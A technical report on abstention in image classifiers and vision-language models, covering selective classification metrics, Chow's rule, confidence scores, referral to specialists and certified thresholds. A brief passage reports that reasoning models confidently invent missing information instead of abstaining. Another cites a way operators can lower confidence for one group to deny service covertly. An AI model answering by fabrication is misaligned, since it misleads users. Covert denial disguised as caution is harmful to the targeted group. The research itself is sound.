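# Abstention in image classifiers, vision-language models and image generators

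## What it means for a model to abstain

A machine learning model abstains when it withholds an output because the output would probably be wrong or because no valid output exists. Most models cannot do this by default. An image classifier, for example, assigns every picture it receives to one of a fixed list of categories, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. A system that can abstain may instead return nothing, ask for more information, or pass the case to a person.

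A model abstains by withholding the kind of output it normally produces. A classifier withholds a label. For example, a screening program may leave a cell image unlabelled and send it to a pathologist. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text, withholds an answer, and may reply instead that the photograph does not show what the user asked about. An image generator withholds a picture, and may explain which part of the request it cannot meet. Errors are easiest to define for labels, since a label is right or wrong. A request for a picture usually has many acceptable results, so "probably wrong" is much harder to define.

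The idea predates modern neural networks and started with images. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting characters and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Researchers have since called this setting "classification with a reject option", "selective classification" and "selective prediction", among other names.

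### A model and an acceptance rule

Selective prediction pairs a model *f* with an acceptance rule *g*. The rule takes the value 1 when the system should release the model's output for an input *x*, and 0 when it should withhold it:

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

In practice, *g* nearly always applies a threshold τ to a confidence score *s(x)*, a number used to rank outputs by how likely they are to be right. The system releases the output if *s(x)* is at least τ. For a classifier, the usual baseline score is the highest probability the model gives to any category.

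Two quantities describe how such a system performs on *N* test inputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, write them in a form that one can compute directly. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives an output:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the outputs that the system gave:

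$$\text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau]}$$

Here 𝟙[·] is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, *yᵢ* is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images, and we sort them by confidence score. For each image, the last two columns show coverage and selective risk if the system keeps that image and every image above it.

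| Image | Score | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

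At a threshold of 0.80, the model classifies six of the ten images and gets one wrong. Coverage is therefore 60%, and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. Without abstention, the error rate would have been 30%.

A single threshold gives one point. Moving the threshold through its whole range traces the risk-coverage curve, and the area under that curve, the AURC, condenses it into one number:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

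where *R(φ)* is the selective risk at coverage φ. Lower is better. For a small test set one can approximate the integral by averaging the selective risks at each coverage level, which for the ten images gives about 0.13. Two reference points help in reading that figure. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of molecules identified from mass spectra, uses a random ordering as its baseline: the expected risk then equals the overall error rate at every coverage level, here 0.30. A perfect ordering would put all three wrong labels at the bottom and score about 0.06.

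Published AURCs are comparable only if they were computed in the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts the integral at a coverage of 1/*n* instead of 0 and divides by the width of the integration range. It also reports that pooling the predictions of five separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five models' AURCs.

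Traub and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the AURC, arguing that it gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If images 1 and 5 of the ten swap scores, a wrong label has the score 0.99 and a right one has 0.88. At threshold 0.80 the system still has 60% coverage and 17% risk, but the AURC rises from 0.13 to 0.34, which is worse than a random ordering would give. Yet the new ordering still ranks right labels above wrong ones more often than chance, in 13 of the 21 possible pairs. The AURC rises so much because selective risk at low coverage is averaged over only a few images, so one high-confidence mistake sharply raises several points of the curve.

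Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all *N* inputs at every threshold, which gives the probability that an output is both wrong and released. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is 0.14 for the altered ordering and about 0.17 for a random one, so it correctly ranks the altered ordering as better. When they tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five. AURC remains the more common measure, but a small difference in AURC between two methods may be due to a few confident mistakes.

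### Chow's rule

The risk-coverage curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing one requires knowing the penalty for abstaining. Chow's rule determines the choice in the simplest case, where the penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for an error and *c* for an abstention.

Let *p(y|x)* be the probability that the correct category is *y*, given the picture *x*. If the system outputs *y*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p(y|x)*, and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost. The cheapest label to output is thus the most probable one. Writing *p*max*(x)* for its probability, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *p*max*(x)*. The cost of abstaining is *c*, whatever the picture. Abstaining is cheaper when

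$$1-p_{\max}(x)>c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\max}(x)<1-c$$

When the highest class probability equals 1 − *c*, answering and abstaining have the same expected cost. If a second opinion from a specialist costs a tenth as much as a wrong label, *c* is 0.1 and the system should abstain whenever its highest class probability is below 0.9. On the ten images in the table, it would label the top four and abstain on the other six, for a total cost of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, compared with 3 for labelling all ten. With two categories, the highest probability can never fall below 0.5, so the system should always answer if abstaining costs at least half as much as an error.

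Some errors are often worse than others, and the rule extends to that case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the general version, in which a model abstains if even the label with the lowest expected loss has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5. For a scan with a 3% chance of showing a tumour, the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for the label "healthy" and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 for the label "tumour". Both exceed 0.5, so the system should refer the scan, even though it gives "healthy" a probability of 97%.

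Many users cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, particularly when errors and referrals are measured in different units. They may find it easier to set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of solution, which combines the best classifier with a threshold on its expected loss for each input, although the threshold differs. A system with a target risk of 5% can accept some pictures with a risk above 5%, because safer pictures bring down the average.

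All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A score can fail in two ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence doesn't match how often the model is right. If we halved every score in the table, the ordering and the AURC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.9 would reject all ten images. A score can also rank wrong outputs above right ones. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, points out that the common corrections for miscalibration cannot fix this because they preserve the order of the scores.

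### Three reasons for withholding an output

A model may abstain for reasons other than a likely error. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, proposes a framework that scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the query has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. The system withholds its response if any score is 0 and responds in full if all are 1. In other cases, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

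The same three reasons for not answering apply to images. A classifier that splits its probability between two species of warbler is likely to be wrong whichever it picks. Some requests have no valid output, such as asking what is written on the back of an envelope when the photograph shows only the front, or asking an image generator for a triangle with four corners. A generator may also decline to produce a deceptive picture of a real person, even though it is able to, because its developer judges the content harmful. In this report, "abstention" means declining because an error is likely or because no valid output exists. Declining a request because of its content is a safety refusal, which matters here mainly because an outside observer can easily mistake it for abstention. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" more broadly to include safety refusals.

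These reasons call for different remedies. A better model will make fewer errors on warblers, but no model can read the back of the envelope. Confidence scores are also a poor guide to whether a valid output exists. Wen and colleagues note that answerability is hard to express in terms of model confidence. A model may well give a fluent, high-probability answer to an unanswerable question.

Coverage and selective risk do not show whether a model was right to withhold an answer. When a test set marks the unanswerable questions, researchers therefore report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model abstains on 30, of which 24 are unanswerable. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. The other six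 abstentions are false refusals. Definitions of recall vary. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, so ten such answers would lower this model's recall to 48%.

An acceptance rule can also serve purposes outside this scheme. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that withholds some confident predictions because they look discriminatory, and passes them to a human reviewer with an explanation (*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*). Rabanser describes how an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group of people and so deny them a service while appearing cautious, even as the model's overall accuracy stays high.

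### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model can be likely to err for two reasons. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data. For example, a classifier that has learned 200 European bird species might receive a sharp photograph of a kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. The classifier is likely to err because its training data contained no kākāpōs. Adding photographs of them, together with a category for the species, would solve the problem.

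Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input or task, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a photograph of a handwritten digit may be so blurred that it could be a 1 or a 7. Among training images with the same blur, some would be labeled 1 and others 7. More of these images would help the model estimate the proportions more accurately, but it still could not tell which digit this photograph shows. A sharper photograph would help, but that would change the input.

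The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, and ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and label. The match is not exact, because ambiguity rejection also covers a model that is too simple for its task, such as one that separates two categories with a straight line when the true boundary is curved. More data does not fix this, even though the images themselves may be clear.

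The distinction affects what information the acceptance rule needs. On the blurred digit, a well-calibrated classifier gives roughly 0.5 to each candidate, so a threshold on the highest probability rejects it. The kākāpō is harder to reject because the classifier must divide a total probability of 1 among the 200 species it has learned, and it may give nearly all of it to one of them. Rabanser notes that the highest class probability tends to be overconfident on unrecognizable inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe separate rejectors, which compare the input with the training data before it reaches the classifier. These suit novel inputs but miss ambiguous ones because they don't use the classifier's output. Chow's derivation assumes the true probabilities are known, so it deals only with aleatoric uncertainty.

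### How language models abstain, and how well

Wen and colleagues survey the many ways researchers have tried to make language models abstain. One is to withhold an answer if the model assigned a low probability to its tokens (words or pieces of words), though these probabilities are often poorly calibrated in models tuned to follow human preferences. Another is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree; semantic entropy, a well-known variant, groups the samples by meaning. A third is to prompt the model to state its confidence, but the stated figures tend to be too high. In self-evaluation, the model receives its own answer, usually in a new conversation, and judges whether it is correct. Finally, developers can train the model to abstain, for example by fine-tuning it on data in which "I don't know" replaces its wrong answers. This training increases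 abstention but can also cause false refusals, and the studies in the survey disagree on whether the skill carries over to new subjects. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses can reduce the false refusals.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of the outcome. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the team deleted the information needed to solve existing problems. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It was accurate on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between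 models deserve some caution.

Recall ranged from near-perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing patient details. On average, Llama 3.1 models abstained about equally well whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

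The reasoning text often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer anyway, so models may struggle less to detect a problem than to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this reading with evidence that large reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect, but have not established, that rewarding correct final answers in training pushes models towards definite responses. In a series of checkpoints from one model's training, abstention dropped after the stage that used such rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. The models in their study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures do not describe current systems.

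## How image classifiers decide to withhold a label

An acceptance rule needs a confidence score for every image, and most scores come from numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A neural network first converts the image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in which images with similar content tend to lie close together. Its last layer converts that vector into one number for each of the *K* categories, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z₁, …, z_K* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

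$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's label is the category with the largest *p_k*.

### Scores from a single network

The maximum softmax probability is the baseline score from the previous section. The logit margin is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x)=\max_k p_k(x)\qquad\qquad s_{\text{margin}}(x)=z_{(1)}(x)-z_{(2)}(x)$$

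The two can rank the same images differently. Suppose a classifier with five categories produces these logits:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 2 |
| B | 4, 3, −2, −2, −2 | 0.73 | 1 |

Suppose a system can label only one of two images. For image A, one category is more probable than four other categories, which are equally probable. For image B, two categories share nearly all of the probability roughly equally. The system would label B if it chose by the highest softmax probability, but A if it chose by margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities for an image.

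The softmax ranking also depends on the scale of the logits. Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, divides every logit by a constant *T*. With *T* = 0.5, the maximum probability becomes 0.93 for A and 0.88 for B, which reverses their order. The margin doubles for both images, so their order by margin stays the same. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the softmax ranking only when there are two categories.

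Distance scores use the feature vector *h(x)* instead of the logits. One takes the distance *r_k* from *h(x)* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training images. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category average *μᵢ*:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-r_k(h(x))\qquad s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_i\,-(h(x)-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_i)$$

The covariance matrix *Σ* describes how the training features vary, so a deviation counts for less in directions where they vary more. An image far from all the training data gets a low score even if its softmax probability is high.

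### Scores from several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) gives the usual recipe, which averages the networks' outputs and takes the highest averaged probability as the score. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, and a second network gives the reverse. Either would pass a threshold of 0.9 alone, but the average is 0.5 for each label. One can also measure disagreement directly, as the share of the *M* networks whose label differs from the ensemble's label *ŷ*:

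$$d(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_m(x)\ne\hat y(x)]$$

Training *M* networks takes *M* times as much compute as training one. Rabanser instead trains a single network, saves copies of it during training, and compares the labels they give an image with the final network's label. If the label kept changing late in training, the method scores the final label as less reliable.

### Classifiers trained to abstain

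Around 2019, several groups tried to build abstention into training instead of adding a score afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) has three output branches on a shared network. One predicts the label, and a second outputs a number between 0 and 1; the system gives the label only if that number exceeds 0.5. The training loss trades errors on the selected images against coverage. A network trained only on that loss could neglect the images it expects to reject, so a third branch learns to label every image. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) sets out, the full objective is a weighted average:

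$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{selective}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The third branch plays no part once training ends.

*Deep Gamblers*, also from 2019, adds an abstention output to a classifier's category outputs. Its loss treats the category outputs as bets and the abstention output as money the gambler keeps back. Huang, Zhang and Zhang's *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds an abstention category, but its training uses a running average of the model's own predictions.

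Huang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, taking the earlier methods' figures from the original papers. At 90% coverage, the error rate was 2.89% for the maximum softmax probability, 2.43% for SelectiveNet, 2.19% for Deep Gamblers and 1.93% for Self-Adaptive Training. Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training did better partly because their classifiers were more accurate to begin with. Without abstention, they mislabelled about 6.1% of images, against 6.8% for the other two. A fairer comparison is the share of its own errors that each method removed by withholding labels from a tenth of the images. That share works out at 62% for the softmax score, 68% for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, and 71% for Self-Adaptive Training.

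The gains were modest, and SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers both need a new training run. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) also had to tune the settings and thresholds of both by brute force, whereas a softmax score needs no new training run or tuning of this kind. The literature review in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports that large comparisons keep finding simple confidence scores hard to beat once the classifier is well trained. Much recent work therefore leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a better score.

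### The likelihood-ratio account

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score by treating abstention as a statistical test. Let *p_c(x)* be the probability density of image *x* among the images that the classifier labels correctly, and *p_w(x)* its density among those it labels wrongly. The ideal score is the ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

A classifier can decide whether to withhold a label by comparing how likely the image is among those it labels correctly with how likely it is among those it labels wrongly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, implies that a threshold on the ratio of these likelihoods lets through the fewest wrong labels of any rule that withholds the same share of correct ones. Any score that ranks images in the same order works equally well.

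The ratio has a simple connection to the probability *q(x)* that the label is right. If *π* is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Since *π* is the same for every image, ranking by the ratio means ranking by *q(x)*. The maximum softmax probability is thus an ideal score if it equals *q(x)*, which is the assumption behind Chow's rule. The margin needs a further assumption. Writing *p₍₁₎* and *p₍₂₎* for the two largest probabilities and *L* for the total of the rest,

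$$s_{\text{margin}}=\ln\frac{p_{(1)}}{1-p_{(1)}}+\ln\!\left(1+\frac{L}{p_{(2)}}\right)$$

The second term distorts the ranking unless nearly all the probability lies on two categories. It is 0.02 for image B but 1.39 for image A, more than two-thirds of A's margin, so B would be the safer image to label if the softmax values were correct. They often aren't, so only experiments can show which score works better.

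Heng and Soh also use the ratio to improve distance scores. An ordinary distance score measures how close an image is to the training data in general. They instead split the training images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong, and measure the distance to each set. If *u_k* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest correctly labelled image and *v_k* the distance to the *k*-th nearest wrongly labelled one, the new score is

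$$s_{\Delta\text{kNN}}(x)=\ln v_k-\ln u_k$$

The density of points around an image is roughly proportional to 1/*u^d* in *d* dimensions, so the difference of logarithms estimates the logarithm of the ideal ratio, up to constants. The estimate is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. A second version, Δ-Mahalanobis, assumes that the features follow bell-shaped distributions. Either version can be added to the logit margin with a suitable weight.

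The tests used three classifiers and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, EVA is larger and more accurate, and CLIP matches images with written class names. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 100 (lower is better), first for ordinary ImageNet photographs and then for a mixture of photographs and sketches of the same categories.

| Score | CLIP | CLIP, with sketches | EVA | EVA, with sketches | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, with sketches |
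|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 9.08 | 12.3 | 3.32 | 8.15 | 9.67 | 23.4 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 6.84 | 2.33 | 5.90 | 8.61 | 24.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.00 | 7.15 | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| Δ-nearest neighbours | 4.60 | 7.55 | 2.60 | 5.91 | 15.3 | 36.0 |
| Δ-nearest neighbours + margin | 3.98 | 6.13 | 2.31 | 5.63 | 8.48 | 24.3 |
| Δ-Mahalanobis + margin | 4.13 | 6.27 | 2.26 | 5.45 | 8.33 | 24.1 |

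Most of the improvement over the softmax score comes from the margin, which requires no extra computation and nearly halves the AURC for CLIP. Adding a Δ score to the margin helps further in every column, but by less. Heng and Soh found the same pattern on other shifted images, including photographs with severe blur and noise, where CLIP's AURC fell from 15.1 with the softmax score to 12.6 with the margin and 11.1 with the best combination. The combined score requires little extra labelling, since 1% of the labelled training images was enough for it to beat the margin on CLIP.

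ResNet-50 is a partial exception. Heng and Soh write that their methods outperform all baselines on it. That is true on average, but the plain softmax score does better when the test includes sketches. Nearest-neighbour distance alone ranks ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet labels slightly worse than a random ordering would. Distance scores evidently depend on the quality of the feature vectors.

A better classifier can also matter more than a better score. Averaged over the four datasets that include all 1,000 categories, EVA with the plain softmax score has an AURC of 5.43, while CLIP with its best combination has 6.43.

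### Ambiguous images, unfamiliar images and missing categories

The right score also depends on why the classifier errs. An ambiguous image, such as the blurred digit in the previous section, fits two or more labels on the list. An unfamiliar image belongs to a category on the list but looks unlike the training examples. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be given a pencil sketch of a robin. In other cases, the true category is not on the list, as with the kākāpō.

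Out-of-distribution detection identifies images that come from a different source than the training data. It overlaps with selective classification but has a different goal. If a classifier trained on photographs correctly labels a sketch of a robin, an out-of-distribution detector should still flag the image, while a selective classifier should output the label. If an image's true category is not among the classifier's labels, both should reject it, since every available label is wrong.

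Gogulapati trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and, using only familiar images, tested how well several scores separated its 708 errors from its 9,292 correct labels. He measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random error receives a lower confidence than a random correct label. The maximum softmax probability and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the categories, both reached 0.923. Distance from the average of the predicted category reached 0.822. Among the 5,000 labels each score ranked as safest, there were 8 errors for the softmax score and 48 for the distance score. The most common errors were dogs labelled as cats and cats labelled as dogs. An image that lies between two categories can still be close to many training images, so it makes sense that distance is the weaker signal here.

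Combining the signals did not help. A logistic regression on softmax probability, entropy and distance reached 0.881, compared with 0.924 without distance. Gogulapati suggests that distance added noise to the ranking of the most confident labels, but he did not test this. Heng and Soh's combinations did help, possibly because they also compare an image with known errors, whereas Gogulapati's distance score used only correctly labelled images. His experiment used one dataset, one training run and a deliberately simple distance measure, so a better measure could still help.

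For at least some classifiers, distance works better than the softmax score when some images belong to categories missing from the classifier's list. Heng and Soh mixed ImageNet with pictures from four collections whose categories were not on the list. For EVA, the average AURC × 100 (lower is better) was 8.20 with the softmax score and 6.62 with nearest-neighbour distance. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the softmax score did better, with 3.32 against 4.00. The table shows that distance also beat the softmax score for EVA on sketches, although the margin beat both. For CLIP, distance alone did worse than the softmax score in all three settings. The combinations of Δ scores with the margin were more dependable, and on missing categories they beat the softmax score for both classifiers.

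SIRC, a score by Xia and Bouganis, was an earlier attempt to catch ordinary errors and missing categories together. It starts from the softmax score *S₁* and uses a second score *S₂*, such as the size of the feature vector, to reduce confidence in unusual images:

$$s_{\text{SIRC}}=-(1-S_1)\left(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\right)$$

The constant *a* is three standard deviations below the average of *S₂* on familiar images, and *b* is one divided by the standard deviation. For an average image, the second bracket is about 1.05, so SIRC stays close to the softmax ranking. For an image six standard deviations below average, it is about 21, so a softmax score even slightly below its maximum leads to a low total. SIRC does not help if *S₂* carries little information about the classifier in use. In Heng and Soh's tests, it did worse than the softmax score alone on missing categories, for both CLIP and EVA.

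### Classifying from a list of names

CLIP and similar models have no fixed list of categories. During training on pictures and their captions, CLIP learns one encoder for images and another for text, which place matching pictures and texts close together. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each candidate category, such as "a photo of a robin". CLIP compares the image's vector *v* with each sentence's vector *t_j* and applies a softmax:

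$$p(t_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp(v^{\top}t_j/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v^{\top}t_k/T)}$$

All vectors have length 1, so each product measures only how closely two directions agree. The temperature *T* is set during training.

Adding a missing category to CLIP may require only a new name, not new photographs, if CLIP has learned what the name means. Heng and Soh therefore argue that unfamiliar images are a more important problem for such models than missing categories. But the confidence score also depends on the other names in the list of candidate names. The same photograph of a husky may get a probability near 1 with the list "dog, cat, car" and a much lower one with a list of sled-dog breeds.

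CLIP can assign high confidence to a wrong label, such as "Siberian husky" for an Eskimo dog. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to estimate the probability that CLIP's label is wrong, without changing CLIP itself. The network takes CLIP's image vector, the text vector of the predicted label, and a weighted mixture of the text vectors of all the candidate labels. An attention mechanism gives more weight in the mixture to labels that are relevant to the image. The network learns from labelled examples of CLIP's successes and failures, with extra weight on failures when they are rare.

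On 13 image datasets, ViLU's average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.932, compared with 0.818 for CLIP's maximum probability. The difference was largest on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where ViLU scored 0.988 and CLIP's probability scored 0.641. CLIP labels only 36% of those images correctly. Lafon and colleagues also removed parts of ViLU's input to test each part's contribution. On ImageNet, the image vector alone gave an AUROC of 0.787, slightly worse than CLIP's own probability. Adding the predicted label's vector raised this to 0.888, and adding the mixture of candidates raised it to 0.895. The mixture helped more when the network had to match images to captions and the candidates kept changing, raising the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.952.

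Those results rely on labelled images from each dataset, which CLIP's own probability does not need. On ImageNet, 2.5% of the training data was enough for ViLU to outperform CLIP's probability. In a stricter test, Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on general web captions and applied it to 12 datasets without further training. Its average false positive rate, at a fixed true positive rate of 95%, was 68.6%, against 70.5% for CLIP's probability. Their figures show ViLU ahead on eight of the datasets, although they write that it won on all 12. Most of its advantage seems to come from learning where CLIP fails on a particular dataset. For a dataset like EuroSAT, the same labels might be better used to train an accurate classifier.

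### Referring images to a person

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam simulate a screening program that labels some cell images as normal or abnormal and refers the rest to a specialist. They used 917 images of single cells to compare one network with an ensemble that averaged that network's probabilities with those of a second network.

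The single network's accuracy was 96.6% and the ensemble's was 97.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They differed far more in how well they ranked their errors. The ensemble's average AURC was 0.0022, about half the single network's 0.0045, and it was lower in all five rounds of testing. When the images were labelled in order of confidence, starting with the most confident, the single network made its first error after 18.3% of them and the ensemble after 72.8%. All 25 of the ensemble's errors were therefore among the remaining 250 or so images, which would have gone to the specialist.

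A single confident mistake could have drastically lowered the 72.8% figure. Albzour and Lam also found this figure by looking at the test results, but a clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance. No specialist took part, so the study does not measure how many of the referred images a person would label correctly. About three-quarters of the cells were abnormal, whereas most samples in real screening are normal.

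The ensemble's confidence values were also less accurate than the single network's, even though they ranked errors better. Averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, which can make confidence too low but still lower the ranking of mistakes that only one network makes. When both systems had to label every image, the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10. A missed abnormality is usually worse than a false alarm, but the AURC weights them equally.

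### Gaps between groups

Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups of images. This happens when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. For instance, a classifier that has mostly seen waterbirds against water may be confidently wrong about a waterbird in a forest.

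Their explanation uses the distribution of signed confidence, which is positive when the label is right and negative when it is wrong. A threshold τ withholds the label of every image whose signed confidence is between −τ and τ. Suppose signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The majority group has 90% of the images and is labelled with 90% accuracy, and the minority group has 10% of the images and is labelled with 40% accuracy. A threshold of 1 raises accuracy among the released labels from 85% to 94% overall and from 90% to 98% for the majority, but lowers it from 40% to 32% for the minority. The minority's curve is centred below zero, so the threshold removes a larger share of its correct labels than of its wrong ones. Only 33% of minority images still receive a label, compared with 62% of majority images.

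The gap can also shrink. If the minority group starts at 70% accuracy in the same example, the threshold raises its accuracy to 83% and narrows the gap from 20 points to 15. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that discusses Jones and colleagues' results, accuracy before any abstention is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will become. A developer can therefore check for the problem before choosing a threshold, but only if the test images have group labels.

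Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when a model is already equally accurate for all groups. They trained such models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This method requires knowing which group each training image belongs to, and they leave open how to get the same result with less information. Even with equal accuracy, a model could still withhold labels more often for one group's images than for another's.

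## Choosing a threshold with an error guarantee

A confidence score only ranks outputs, so someone still has to choose a threshold. A threshold that keeps errors low on a labelled sample may let through more errors on new inputs. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how often this happens when vision-language models answer questions about medical images. The study used the lowest threshold at which at most 20% of the accepted answers in a labelled sample were wrong. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. The lowest threshold that passes is often one where the sample happened to contain few errors. A certified threshold leaves a margin for this chance variation, and with it the error rate exceeded 20% in only 1 of 210 cases in the same study.

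### From counted errors to a certified threshold

The procedure needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that played no part in training the classifier or its score.

1. Fix the classifier, the score and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. At each threshold, count the calibration images that the system would accept, *n*, and the wrong labels among them, *k*.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted images.
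4. Keep the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target, since the lowest threshold gives the highest coverage. If no threshold qualifies, abstain on everything.

The bound in step 3 is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. If the true rate were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors among *n* independent images would be a binomial sum. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of *b* at which this chance falls to δ:

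$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049, 59 accepted images without an error are enough to certify a 5% risk at 95% confidence. With 58 images the value is 0.051, slightly above δ. Ten errors among 500 accepted images give an observed error rate of 2% but an upper bound of about 3.4%, so that threshold would meet a 5% target but not a 3% target.

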